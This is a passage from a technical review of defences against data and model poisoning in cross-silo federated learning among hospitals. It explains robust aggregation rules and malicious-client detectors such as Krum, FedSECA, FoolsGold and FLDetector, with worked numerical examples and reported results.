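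Pati and colleagues present this as evidence that federated learning is robust to poor data. That conclusion is reasonable for 71 sites, but a federation of three would have much less good data to outweigh a faulty site.

The guide that Bujotzek and colleagues wrote after building the German hospital federation lists "malicious data" as a problem that shows up only as worse performance at particular sites. Their solution deals with invalid samples that earlier checks missed, so they probably mean faulty data rather than sabotage.

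Neither federation reported a proven case of deliberate poisoning, but this is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare. Both noticed their problems through poor performance, and a backdoor barely affects performance on ordinary scans. An organisation that caught a partner cheating might also settle the matter privately. The two reports do show that harmful data can get into a working federation without any attacker, so the server needs some protection even if every member is honest.

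## Can the server limit the harm without identifying the attacker?

The server can protect the model without knowing which client is at fault. It can replace the plain average with a rule that limits how far a minority of bad updates can move the result. Researchers call this robust aggregation.

Plain averaging does not limit the harm a single client can do. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi et al., 2017) proved that one malicious client that knows the other updates can make a weighted average equal any value it chooses. Suppose five clients have equal weight and the model has a single parameter (the values are invented). The four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.075. The attacker sends −10, so the average of all five is −1.14 and the parameter moves the wrong way. To produce any other average U, the attacker would send 5·U − 4.3, because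 the honest updates add up to 4.3. A good aggregation rule should return something close to 1.075 from these five numbers.

### Limiting the length of an update

The simplest remedy is norm bounding. The norm of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server shortens every update whose norm exceeds a limit τ and then averages as usual:

shortened Δₖ = Δₖ · min(1, τ / ‖Δₖ‖)

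If the server clips each update to a norm of at most τ and weights all K clients equally, no client can contribute more than τ/K to the average. This stops model replacement, which relies on a greatly enlarged update.

*FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) sets τ to the median of the clients' norms, as one step of a longer method. In the example the median norm is 1.1, so the attacker's −10 becomes −1.1 and the honest 1.3 becomes 1.1. The average is then 0.6, which has the right sign but is little more than half the honest average, because the attacker's update still has the wrong sign and the largest norm allowed.

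Centred clipping limits the distance from a reference point v instead of the length. The reference is usually the combined update from the previous round:

new v = v + (1/K) · Σ (Δₖ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖Δₖ − v‖)

Suppose v is 0.8 and τ is 0.5. The honest updates all lie within 0.5 of the reference, so they count in full, while the attacker's difference of −10.8 shrinks to −0.5. The result is 0.92, and repeating the step brings it to 0.95. A tight limit works here because the honest updates lie close to the reference. With τ = 100, the rule would shorten nothing and return −1.14 again.

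### Taking a middle value

The coordinate-wise median is the middle value for each parameter, here 1.0. The trimmed mean removes a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β)·K)

With β = 0.2 and five clients, the server removes −10 and 1.3 and averages the other three, which also gives 1.0. Neither result would change if the attacker sent −1,000.

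Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate these rules can be when all clients draw their records from the same distribution. Let r be the number of records per client and α the fraction of clients that are malicious. For loss functions with a single, well-curved minimum, they showed that no method can bring the error below the order of

(1/√r) · (α + 1/√K)

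The trimmed mean achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. So does the median if each client has at least about as many records as there are clients, a condition hospitals meet. More honest clients reduce the second term, but if the malicious share stays the same, only more records per client reduce the first. The main weakness of this result is that it assumes a single distribution, while hospitals' data differ.

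Both rules also treat each parameter separately, so the result may resemble no client's update. Suppose three honest hospitals send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average is 1/3 for each parameter, but the median is zero for each, so the model learns nothing. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, without strong assumptions about the data, the error of both rules can grow with the square root of the number of parameters. For a network with 11.2 million parameters, that is a factor of about 3,300 in the worst case.

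The geometric median avoids this by treating each update as one point. It is the point v with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

v = the point that minimises Σ ‖v − Δₖ‖

For the three hospitals, the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the average. With a single parameter, it is the ordinary median, so the five-client example again gives 1.0. The distances are not squared, so a distant update has no more influence than a near one.

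No simple formula gives the geometric median of many updates, so RFA (robust federated aggregation) approximates it by repeatedly taking a weighted average. Each time, it weights every update by one divided by its distance from the last estimate. Starting from the plain average of −1.14, the next three estimates are 0.42, 0.88 and 0.93. By the third step, the attacker has about 0.1% of the weight.

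### Choosing updates by their neighbours

Krum, the rule Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects a single client's update and discards all the others. The server first decides on f, the number of malicious clients it wants to withstand. It then gives every update a score:

score of client i = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over the K − f − 2 updates nearest to Δᵢ

The update with the lowest score wins. With five clients and f = 1, each update has two neighbours:

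| Update | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 239.81 |

Krum therefore returns 1.0. It counts only the nearest updates because two colluding attackers could otherwise help each other. Suppose the attacker at −10 had an accomplice, a sixth client that sent −1.14. The −10 would pull the average of all six updates down to exactly −1.14, so the accomplice's update would have the smallest sum of squared distances to the rest. When only the nearest neighbours count, −1.14 is still an outlier.

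Relying on one client's update wastes the others' work, so Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 4, it removes only the −10 update and returns 1.075, the average of the honest updates. Blanchard and colleagues suggested scoring the updates once and taking the best m, but had no proof that this was safe. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives a guarantee for a slightly adapted version. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) bounds Multi-Krum's error by a different measure and lists several experiments in which it did better than Krum.

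Two updates can be close in overall distance even if they differ greatly in one parameter. Suppose honest updates to 10,000 parameters typically differ by 0.01 in each. The distance between them is then 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. An update that matches an honest one except in a single parameter, where it is off by 1, is also at distance 1 from it. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan, which addresses this in two steps. The server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select K − 2f updates. For each parameter, it then averages the K − 4f selected values closest to their median. Bulyan can't be applied to the example because five clients are too few.

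Krum, Multi-Krum and the first step of Bulyan remove whole updates, which excludes their senders for that round. The median and the trimmed mean remove single values, so a client may count for one parameter and not for another. Norm bounding, centred clipping and the geometric median only reduce an update's influence. Removal by these rules does not show that a client is malicious. Multi-Krum with m = K − f removes f updates in every round, even when all clients are honest. If an honest fifth hospital replaced the attacker, the rule would still leave out one hospital each round, probably the one with the most unusual patients.

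### Too few clients, and an unknown number of attackers

Krum's original guarantee against f malicious clients requires at least 2f + 3 clients in total, and Bulyan requires at least 4f + 3. The median and the geometric median require only an honest majority.

| Malicious clients (f) | Honest majority (2f + 1) | Krum (2f + 3) | Bulyan (4f + 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
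| 3 | 7 | 9 | 15 |

Many of the federations described earlier are too small for Krum or Bulyan. The Cancer AI Alliance, with four centres, has too few for Krum even against one attacker. The six German radiology hospitals could use Krum against one attacker but not Bulyan. DataTools4Heart, with seven hospitals, has just enough for Bulyan against one attacker.

Krum can select an attacker's update if there are too few clients relative to the number of attackers. Suppose three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two attackers both send −10. If the server correctly sets f = 2, Krum compares each update with only one neighbour. The attackers' updates are identical, so both score zero and Krum selects one of them. With seven clients, including the same two attackers, Krum would compare each update with three neighbours, and at least two of an attacker's neighbours would be honest.

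The trimmed mean also fails if the server underestimates f. If it removes one value from each end, one −10 remains and the result is −2.7, whereas the plain median is 0.9. Overestimating f is safer but discards more honest updates. With five clients, removing two values from each end leaves only the median. Nobody can tell the server the true value of f, but with five clients it must be zero, one or two if the majority is honest.

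Later versions of Krum have a lower minimum. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) and Bareilles and colleagues count one more neighbour than the original and prove that the error stays bounded whenever honest clients are in the majority. The bound can be too loose to be reassuring, though. Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule by

κ = (squared distance from the honest average) / (variance of the honest updates)

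in the worst case. They show that no rule can guarantee a κ below f/(K − 2f). For one attacker, this limit is 1/48 with 50 clients, 1/8 with ten, 1/3 with five and 1 with three. In a federation of three, then, an attacker can in the worst case push the result a full standard deviation away from the honest average, whichever rule the server uses. With five clients and one attacker, their formulas put κ between 1 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum with m = 4. The ranges overlap, so the theory does not settle which is safer at that size.

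The original guarantee for Krum also depends on how much the honest updates vary. For five clients and one attacker, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the true update to be at least 4.2 times the standard deviation of the honest ones. The honest updates in the example meet this condition, with an average of 1.075 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Late in training, the true update approaches zero while the variation remains, so the condition fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that training reaches a region where little improvement is left, not that it reaches the best model.

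### Rules designed for organisations

Benjamin and colleagues designed FedSECA for cross-silo federations. It assumes an honest majority but does not need to know f. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It compares the signs of every two clients' updates, parameter by parameter. A client's voting weight is the share of clients it mostly agrees with, minus the share it mostly disagrees with, or zero if that is negative.
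2. It shortens each update to the median norm, caps each entry at the median size for that parameter, and keeps only the largest 10% of each client's entries.
3. For each parameter, the clients vote on whether it should rise or fall, using the weights from step 1.
4. The server averages only the entries that have the winning sign.

In the five-client example, each honest client agrees with four clients, including itself, and disagrees with one, so its weight is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The attacker's weight is zero. Step 2 turns the updates into 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and −1.1 (selecting the largest 10% makes no sense with one parameter). The server chooses the positive sign and averages the four positive values to get 1.025.

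Benjamin and colleagues tested FedSECA on three image collections: CIFAR-10 photographs divided unevenly among five clients, satellite images divided among seven European regions, and skin images from the six clients of the FLamby dataset. In each case, two clients were malicious and could see all the honest updates. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well the model classifies images when some classes are rarer than others. A perfect model scores 1. "Overall" is the average over seven attacks and a run without an attack, according to the supplement to *FedSECA*.

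| Rule | Photographs: no attack | Overall | Satellite: no attack | Overall | Skin: no attack | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Centred clipping | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Krum | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
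| FedSECA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

FedSECA was the only method that never collapsed, but its advantage was larger on the photographs than on the skin images. The best of the ten other defences scored 0.51 overall on both, which was almost the same as FedSECA on the skin images. Without an attack, FedSECA lowered the skin model's score by a third, from 0.77 to 0.51. Hospitals that consider an attack unlikely might reasonably decide against using it for that reason.

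The comparison also puts some of the older rules at a disadvantage. Krum's original guarantee does not cover two attackers among five or six clients, and with five clients the trimmed mean removed only one value from each end. Centred clipping used a limit of 100 throughout, and a lower limit might have worked better.

Krum did badly even without an attack, because it selects one client's update each round and the clients' data differ. Bucketing, which averages updates in small groups, and nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with those closest to it, are meant to reduce this problem when applied before a rule like Krum. On the satellite images, Krum scored 0.54 without an attack and 0.98 under one in which malicious clients send updates slightly off the honest average. Krum probably chose those updates, which represented all the regions better than any single honest update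 did.

Benjamin and colleagues also repeated the test on the photographs with one part of FedSECA removed at a time. Without shortening, a simple scaling attack reduced the score to 0.02. Without the voting weights, updates that reverse the honest average had the same effect. Without the selection of large entries, small shifts within the honest range did too. Each part seems to guard against a particular known attack, so it is unclear how FedSECA would perform against a new one.

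Computing time matters little at the scale of most cross-silo federations. For both Krum and FedSECA, it grows with the square of the number of clients. With eight clients and a network of 11.2 million parameters, plain averaging took 0.35 seconds, the geometric median 1.5, Krum 1.8 and FedSECA 12.3, according to the supplement. With 256 clients, FedSECA took more than two hours, but few cross-silo federations will be that large.

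*Secure Model Aggregation Against Poisoning Attacks for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to object to rules such as Krum, which is that discarding updates is unfair to honest members whose work never reaches the model. Its rule, Romoa-AFL, keeps every client and adjusts the weights given to their updates. For each layer of the network, the server sorts the updates into clusters and gives more weight to clusters that lie close to others. Once only two clusters remain, the larger one gets more weight. The server also carries over part of the previous round's weights and limits extreme values before it combines the clusters.

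With five clients, Romoa-AFL uses only two clusters from the start. In the example, −10 would form its own cluster. The published weight formula compresses differences so much that this cluster would get about 35% of the weight, more than the 20% an attacker gets under plain averaging. With so few clients, the protection would have to come from limiting extreme values.

Mao and colleagues did not test a federation that small. They used images of handwritten digits and house numbers, with 10 to 200 participants, up to half of them malicious. In the worst case of an untargeted attack, the model reached about 76% accuracy under Romoa-AFL, compared with 70% under their earlier rule, Romoa, although Romoa did better against some targeted attacks. Romoa-AFL usually served honest participants more equally than two methods designed for fairness, but not with ten participants and one attacker, the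 setting most like a cross-silo federation. In that setting, though, the two fairness methods were about 20% less accurate on average.

Attackers can exploit the reliance on past behaviour by behaving well while the server calculates their weights and sending poisoned updates afterwards. Mao and colleagues simulated 40 such attackers among 100 participants. The attackers knew the rule but could not see the honest updates, and they succeeded 26% of the time. Mao and colleagues suggest varying the number of rounds over which the server calculates the weights, so that attackers can't predict when their behaviour will affect their weights. A different attack, in which the 40 attackers could see the honest updates and kept their poisoned ones as close to them as possible, succeeded 78% of the time.

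## How are malicious clients detected from the updates they send?

Robust aggregation limits the effect of a bad update, but the server's operator may also want to know who sent it. A detector scores each client by how suspicious its updates look and flags those whose scores pass a threshold. Unlike Multi-Krum, which removes the same number of updates in every round, a detector must also determine whether any client should be removed.

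Every threshold risks false alarms and missed detections. Suppose two of ten hospitals are malicious, and the server flags one of them along with two honest ones. Its recall, the share of malicious clients that it flags, is 50%. Its precision, the share of flagged clients that are malicious, is one third. It has also flagged 25% of the honest clients.

### Outliers within one round

A detector can compare the directions of the updates in a single round. Updates that would change the model in similar ways point in similar directions, and the cosine distance measures how far two directions differ:

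cosine distance = 1 − cos(angle between the updates)

It is 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions. Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *ASMR*, use it to find faulty clients as well as malicious ones. The server calculates dᵢ, client i's average cosine distance to all the others, and then an outlier factor:

outlier factor of client i = dᵢ · (average of 1/dⱼ over the other clients j)

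Suppose four honest clients are at distance 0.2 from each other and an attacker is at distance 1 from each of them. Each honest client has an average distance of 0.4 to the other clients and an outlier factor of 0.85, while the attacker has an outlier factor of 2.5. The server sorts the factors, finds the largest gap between neighbouring values and excludes every client above that gap, which in this example is only the attacker.

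This threshold adapts to the number of bad clients, which the server doesn't need to know. However, one gap is almost always the largest, even if every client is honest. If five honest hospitals have factors of 0.97, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.04, the largest gap is between the last two, so the server excludes the hospital at 1.04. Konstantin and colleagues report no test in which all clients were honest.

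They tested ASMR with ten clients that trained for 12 rounds to classify images of colorectal cancer tissue. The bad clients added noise to their updates, reversed the sign of their updates, or trained on images with simulated artefacts such as grease spots. When the same three clients misbehaved in every round, ASMR found all of them for each type of fault, with almost no false alarms. In a harder test, four clients each misbehaved with a probability of 75% per round, while Multi-Krum always removed three updates:

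| Fault | ASMR: found | False alarms | Model accuracy | Multi-Krum: found | False alarms | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 2.4% | 92.5% | 84.2% | 8.4% | 90.2% |
| Reversed sign | 100% | 0% | 93.1% | 87.7% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| Artefacts | 100% | 0% | 93.4% | 83.3% | 7.1% | 62.1% |
| Mixture | 98.0% | 4.0% | 90.1% | 86.8% | 9.5% | 79.8% |

In about 32% of rounds (0.75⁴), all four clients sent bad updates, so Multi-Krum let at least one through. When the bad updates had reversed signs, this was enough to ruin the model.

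The experiment used a realistic number of clients for a cross-silo federation, but unrealistic data. Each client received an equal random share of images from the same 86 tissue slides, so honest clients should differ little. Konstantin and colleagues call the dataset homogeneous and say that tests on heterogeneous data are still needed. They also assume that bad clients act independently. If so, ASMR might work even when most clients are bad, because the bad clients' updates would not resemble each other.

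Angles between updates may also become less useful for detecting attackers late in training. *Shielding Federated Learning* (2022) found that the cosine similarity between honest updates fell sharply towards zero after several rounds, even though all clients had the same data distribution. Honest updates are then roughly at right angles to each other, and an attacker's update may be too.

ASMR partly avoids this problem because it compares the clients' whole models. Suppose the shared model has length 100, two honest updates have length 1 and an attacker's has length 10, all at right angles to each other and to the shared model. The cosine distance between any two updates is then 1. The distance between the resulting models is 0.0001 for the honest pair and 0.005 for the attacker and either honest client, so the attacker stands out because its update is larger.

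*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) also looks for outliers by angle but does not always exclude a client. It uses HDBSCAN, which groups points that lie close together and labels the rest as outliers. A cluster must contain more than half of the clients, so there can be only one, and it may include all of them. This works if malicious clients are in the minority and honest clients send similar updates. If four honest hospitals use one type of scanner and two others use another, the server might exclude the two.

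Nguyen and colleagues do not expect clustering to catch every attacker, since a careful one can plant a backdoor with an update that points in nearly the same direction as the honest ones. FLAME therefore has two further steps. The server shortens the remaining updates to the median length and averages them. It then adds random noise to every parameter of the new model to blur any backdoor that is left. The standard deviation of the noise is

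σ = λ·S, with λ = (1/ε) · √(2 · ln(1.25/δ))

where S is the median length of the updates. The values ε and δ come from differential privacy, a technique that adds enough noise to hide whether any particular record was in the data. Smaller values mean more noise and a stronger guarantee.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, λ is about 4.8. The noise in each single parameter would be nearly five times as large as an entire update, which would make a neural network useless. A working federation would need a much larger ε, which gives a weaker guarantee. The proof also covers only linear models, so the evidence for FLAME on neural networks is experimental. Nguyen and colleagues report that it removed backdoors with little loss of accuracy in image classification, word prediction and intrusion detection for networks of connected devices. The last two tasks are closer to cross-device learning than to a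 federation of hospitals.

### Clients that are too similar

Colluding attackers can evade outlier detection because their updates may agree with each other more than honest ones do. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) therefore treat similar updates as suspicious. They reason that honest clients have different data and so send different updates, while clients under one attacker's control all push the model towards the same goal.

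Poisoning can work much better with two attackers than with one. In one experiment, ten honest clients each held images of a single handwritten digit, and the attackers labelled 1s as 7s. With plain averaging, the model misread 35.9% of the 1s as 7s when there was one attacker and 96.2% when there were two.

Their defence, FoolsGold, gives similar clients less weight. In the full version, the server adds up each client's updates over all rounds, so that random variation partly cancels out, and compares the sums. For each client it calculates

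αᵢ = 1 − (highest cosine similarity between client i and any other client)

A correction protects honest clients that happen to resemble an attacker. The server then divides every α by the largest one and exaggerates the differences between clients. With the setting used in the experiments, a client whose α is below about 0.38 after the division gets no weight, and one above about 0.62 gets full weight. The server doesn't need to know how many attackers there are.

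Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold with 10, 23 or 50 honest clients, mostly without summing past updates. It withstood 990 colluding attackers against ten honest clients. It did worst against a lone attacker, who has no accomplice sending similar updates. In one such test, on network intrusion records, it mistook an honest client for the attacker's accomplice and penalised it.

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold with about as many honest clients as a cross-silo federation has, but they assume that an attacker can create many fake clients, which is hard to do among hospitals that know each other. A single compromised hospital is more likely, and FoolsGold offers little protection against it.

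It could also harm honest hospitals with similar patients. Suppose two hospitals in the same city have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and a third has a similarity of 0.2 to each. After the correction, the pair each get α = 0.1 and the third gets about 0.96. Dividing by the largest value leaves the pair at about 0.1, so they lose all their weight and the model learns only from the third hospital.

Fung and colleagues found some evidence against this concern. They gave ten honest clients data from the same distribution and added five attackers, whose success rate stayed below 1%. The honest updates still differed because each client trained on small random batches. Hospitals that go through all their records before sending an update would average out much of this variation, so their updates might look more alike. The low success rate shows that the attackers lost their influence, but it doesn't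 show whether all the honest clients kept theirs.

Anastasiadis and Refanidis (2025), in *Defending Federated Learning from Collaborative Poisoning Attacks*, look for clients whose updates stay similar across rounds. In each round, the server measures the distance between every two clients' updates to the network's last layer and lists each client's K nearest neighbours. After training, it links pairs that were neighbours unusually often, then searches for cliques, which are groups in which every client is linked to every other. Large cliques are less likely to arise by chance, so the server applies a lower threshold to them.

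The tests had 30 clients, three to seven of them malicious, and ran for ten rounds on stroke records and simulated bank transactions. The malicious clients all falsified the same kind of record, for example by labelling legitimate payments as fraud. On the stroke records, the method had 89% precision and 96% recall. On the bank data, recall was 94%, but precision was only 63%, so more than a third of the accusations were false.

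Results also depended on K. On the bank data, with four attackers and K = 8, the method flagged 12 clients, eight of them honest. With seven attackers and K = 4, it found only two of them. Anastasiadis and Refanidis recommend setting K above the expected number of attackers, but a server can only guess that number. They acknowledge that honest clients sometimes form cliques by chance.

A test with 30 clients is relevant to a large cross-silo federation but not to one with five members, because with K = 4 each member would be a neighbour of all the others. The check runs only after training, which is too late to protect the model, but the operator could use the result to investigate members or retrain without them.

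### Inconsistency over time

A hospital with unusual patients may differ from the others in every round, but it should do so consistently. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, therefore compare each client with its own past. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It predicts each client's update from the client's previous one: predicted Δᵢ = previous Δᵢ + H · (last change in the shared model). H is a matrix that describes how updates change as the shared model moves. The server estimates one H for all clients from the recent history of the shared model and the combined updates.
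2. It measures the distance between the predicted update and the one it received, and divides this by the sum of the distances for all clients.
3. It averages the result over the last ten rounds to get the client's suspicion score.
4. It checks whether the scores fall into more than one group, by comparing how tightly they cluster with how tightly random numbers would. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups and flags the one with the higher average score.

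If the server flags anyone, it removes those clients and restarts training with the rest.

Suppose five clients with equal weight train a model with one parameter (the values are invented). Their previous updates averaged 0.10, so the shared model rose by 0.10. If H is −0.5, the server expects every update to be 0.05 lower than before:

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
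| Previous update | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Predicted update | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Received update | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.27 |
| Distance | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Share of total distance | 3% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 93% |

Client 5 accounts for nearly all of the inconsistency. If it had already sent −0.25 in the previous round, the shared model would have risen by only 0.038. The prediction for client 5 would then have been −0.269 and its distance only 0.001, even though its update is far from everyone else's. FLDetector can therefore tolerate a client that is always different, provided that H is reasonably accurate for that client.

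FLDetector relies on malicious clients inventing their updates instead of computing them by normal training. A client that trains normally on falsified records would be about as predictable as an honest one, because the prediction formula holds whether or not the labels are correct. FLDetector therefore defends against model poisoning but would probably miss simple label flipping. Zhang and colleagues prove that honest clients have lower expected scores than malicious ones, but only when clients have identically distributed data and attackers reverse the sign of their updates.

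The FLDetector experiments had 100 or 300 clients, 28% of them malicious, and all clients took part in every round. Detection began in round 50. When the server combined updates with the coordinate-wise median, FLDetector made no errors on handwriting from 300 writers under any of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it made no errors against three of the attacks. Against the fourth, which keeps its changes within the normal range, it missed 7% of the malicious clients and flagged 15% of the honest ones. Under an untargeted attack on the model trained on the photographs, removing the flagged clients raised accuracy from 27.8% to 65.9%, about the same as without an attack.

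Detection was less reliable with plain averaging. On handwritten digits, FLDetector flagged 22% of honest clients and missed about three of the 28 clients that used scaled updates to plant a backdoor. Those three were enough for the backdoor to succeed 99.6% of the time. A server using FLDetector therefore still needs a robust aggregation rule for the attackers it misses.

These tests also use more clients than most cross-silo federations have. A server with 100 clients can lose 15% of the honest ones and still have plenty of data. With five clients, it would have only five scores to sort into groups, and one false alarm would remove a fifth of the members.

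Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, forecast all clients' models together. Their method, FLANDERS, arranges the models from round t in a matrix Θₜ with one column per client and one row per parameter. The server predicts the next matrix as

predicted Θₜ = A · Θₜ₋₁ · B

A describes how the parameters influence each other, and B describes how the clients' models are related. The server estimates both from the last two rounds. A client's score is the distance between its predicted and actual columns, and the server keeps the k clients with the lowest scores. It replaces the columns of flagged clients with earlier ones or with the shared model, so that poisoned data does not affect later forecasts.

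FLANDERS assumes that honest training is more predictable than an attack, so it does not need an honest majority. Gabrielli and colleagues tested it on four image datasets with 100 clients, moderately uneven data (α = 0.5) and four untargeted attacks. With 80% of clients malicious, it flagged every malicious client and no honest ones in every test. With 20% malicious, it did the same against three of the attacks. The fourth attack searches for the most damaging update, and on two of the datasets only 13% of the clients that FLANDERS flagged were malicious, compared with the 20% expected from flagging clients at random.

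Precision equals recall in all the reported results. This happens only if the server flags exactly as many clients as are malicious, which suggests that the tests used the right value of k. Gabrielli and colleagues say that FLANDERS does not need to know the number of attackers, but a real server would have to choose k or another threshold without knowing that number.

In the same tests, FLDetector did no better than chance. Gabrielli and colleagues attribute this partly to uneven data and partly to their choosing new attackers at random every round. FLDetector averages scores over several rounds, so it is slow to notice a client that has just turned malicious. A hacked hospital would more likely stay compromised for many rounds, like the attackers in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

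Gabrielli and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with ten clients, three of them malicious. The malicious clients had higher average scores than the honest ones under every attack, but sometimes only slightly. On handwritten digits, under the attack that had evaded FLANDERS, malicious clients averaged 0.64 and honest clients 0.54. Small federations also provide less data for the forecast. The server samples 500 parameters, so the matrix A has 250,000 entries, but with ten clients the server must estimate them from only 10,000 observed values.

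History-based methods work better when every client takes part in every round, as is normal in cross-silo learning. Both FLDetector and FLANDERS predict a client's next update from its last one. If a server selects 10% of clients at random each round, only about one in ten of those selected also took part in the previous round. For the rest, FLANDERS can only measure the distance to the current shared model, which does not show whether a client's updates are consistent over time. With full participation, the server can also average a client's scores over ten consecutive rounds, which reduces random error by a factor of about three (√10) if the errors are independent.

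The server still needs enough rounds to build a history. The tests of ASMR ended after 12 rounds and those of clique detection after ten, long before FLDetector would begin detection by default. Zhang and colleagues found that starting earlier made detection only slightly less accurate, so a shorter wait may be acceptable.

### Trends in the reported loss

A server can also monitor how each client's training loss changes. The loss is a measure of the model's error on the client's data, and it normally falls gradually. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, have each client report its loss along with its update. The server calculates

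relative change = |current loss − previous loss| / previous loss

The server flags a client if its loss changes by a very large percentage, which may indicate poisoning, or by a very small percentage while the loss is still high, which may indicate free-riding. For example, a fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.72 is a 10% change, and a jump from 0.72 to 2.40 is a 233% change.

A flagged client stays in the federation, but its updates count for less during the next few rounds. If one of five clients has its weight reduced from 1 to 0.1 while the others stay at 1, its share of the average falls from 20% to 2.4% (0.1/4.1). The client regains its full weight if its loss then follows a normal pattern for long enough. An honest hospital flagged after replacing a scanner would therefore lose influence only temporarily.

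Bhaskar and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with five clients, one of them malicious, and unevenly distributed data. After 20 rounds, the model reached 84% accuracy, compared with 41% under plain averaging. The federation size is realistic, but they tested only one attack on one easy dataset.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Bhaskar and colleagues describe an attacker that falsifies its reported loss, but plain averaging doesn't use reported losses, so a false loss alone can't have reduced accuracy to 41%. The attacker's updates may have been harmful too, or the uneven data may have caused part of the drop. They report no test without an attacker, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

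The method also depends on clients reporting their losses truthfully, or falsifying them carelessly enough to be detected. The server cannot check a reported loss against the client's private data. If a malicious client sent a harmful update every round but reported a smoothly falling loss, the server would give it full weight.

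## How do trusted data and checks at the source expose poisoned data?

If the server has some trusted data of its own, it can test each client's model itself instead of relying on the losses that clients report. It also no longer needs an honest majority, because it can compare each client with the trusted data rather than with the other clients.

### Testing each client's model

To test a client, the server adds the client's update to the shared model and measures the loss of the result on a validation set. In an invented example, the shared model has a loss of 0.50, and five clients' updates, tested separately, give losses of 0.47, 0.48, 0.49, 0.52 and 0.90. A server that accepts only updates that lower the loss would exclude the last two clients, although 0.52 could easily come from an honest hospital with unusual patients. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized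 Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) proposes judging each client against the current round instead, which would probably exclude only the client at 0.90. With this method, the server still kept fewer honest clients when their data was more uneven (α = 0.1 instead of 0.5).

A small validation set reveals only large differences. If a model classifies 90% of images correctly, its measured accuracy on 100 images has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a drop of 2 points could be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes 3,600 images.

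In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server sets the cutoff from the losses themselves. It sorts the losses into two groups, starting from the lowest and the highest value, and averages only the models in the low-loss group. In the example, it would discard only the model with a loss of 0.90. The server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious.

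Kritharakis and colleagues say the method needs only two honest participants, the server and one client. Their argument covers a simpler version, in which the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the trusted data. On that data, the chosen model does at least as well as the average honest one, however many clients are malicious. Its true loss can exceed the honest average by at most 2δ, where δ is the largest possible gap between a model's loss on the trusted data and its true loss. The guarantee is therefore weaker when loss on the trusted data is a poor estimate of true loss.

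They tested the method with ten clients, five of which turned malicious in round 15 of 50. The table gives the average accuracy from then on, in per cent:

| Rule | Photographs: no attack | False labels | Reversed sign | Digits: no attack | False labels | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 67.3 | 31.8 | 1.9 | 98.4 | 36.7 | 9.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 66.6 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 98.5 | 49.8 | 98.3 |
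| Loss clustering | 67.0 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Multi-Krum failed against false labels on the digits, probably because the attackers' updates resembled each other more than the honest ones did. Loss clustering does not have this weakness. However, the server had 4,000 to 5,000 trusted images, about as many as each client had, and a hospital federation might struggle to collect that many.

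Like ASMR, the method also discards at least one client's model in every round, even if every client is honest. This barely reduced accuracy in the experiment, where all clients had the same kind of data, but in a real federation with more varied data it could exclude the same hospital in every round. Kritharakis and colleagues leave tests on heterogeneous data to future work.

### Comparing updates with the server's own

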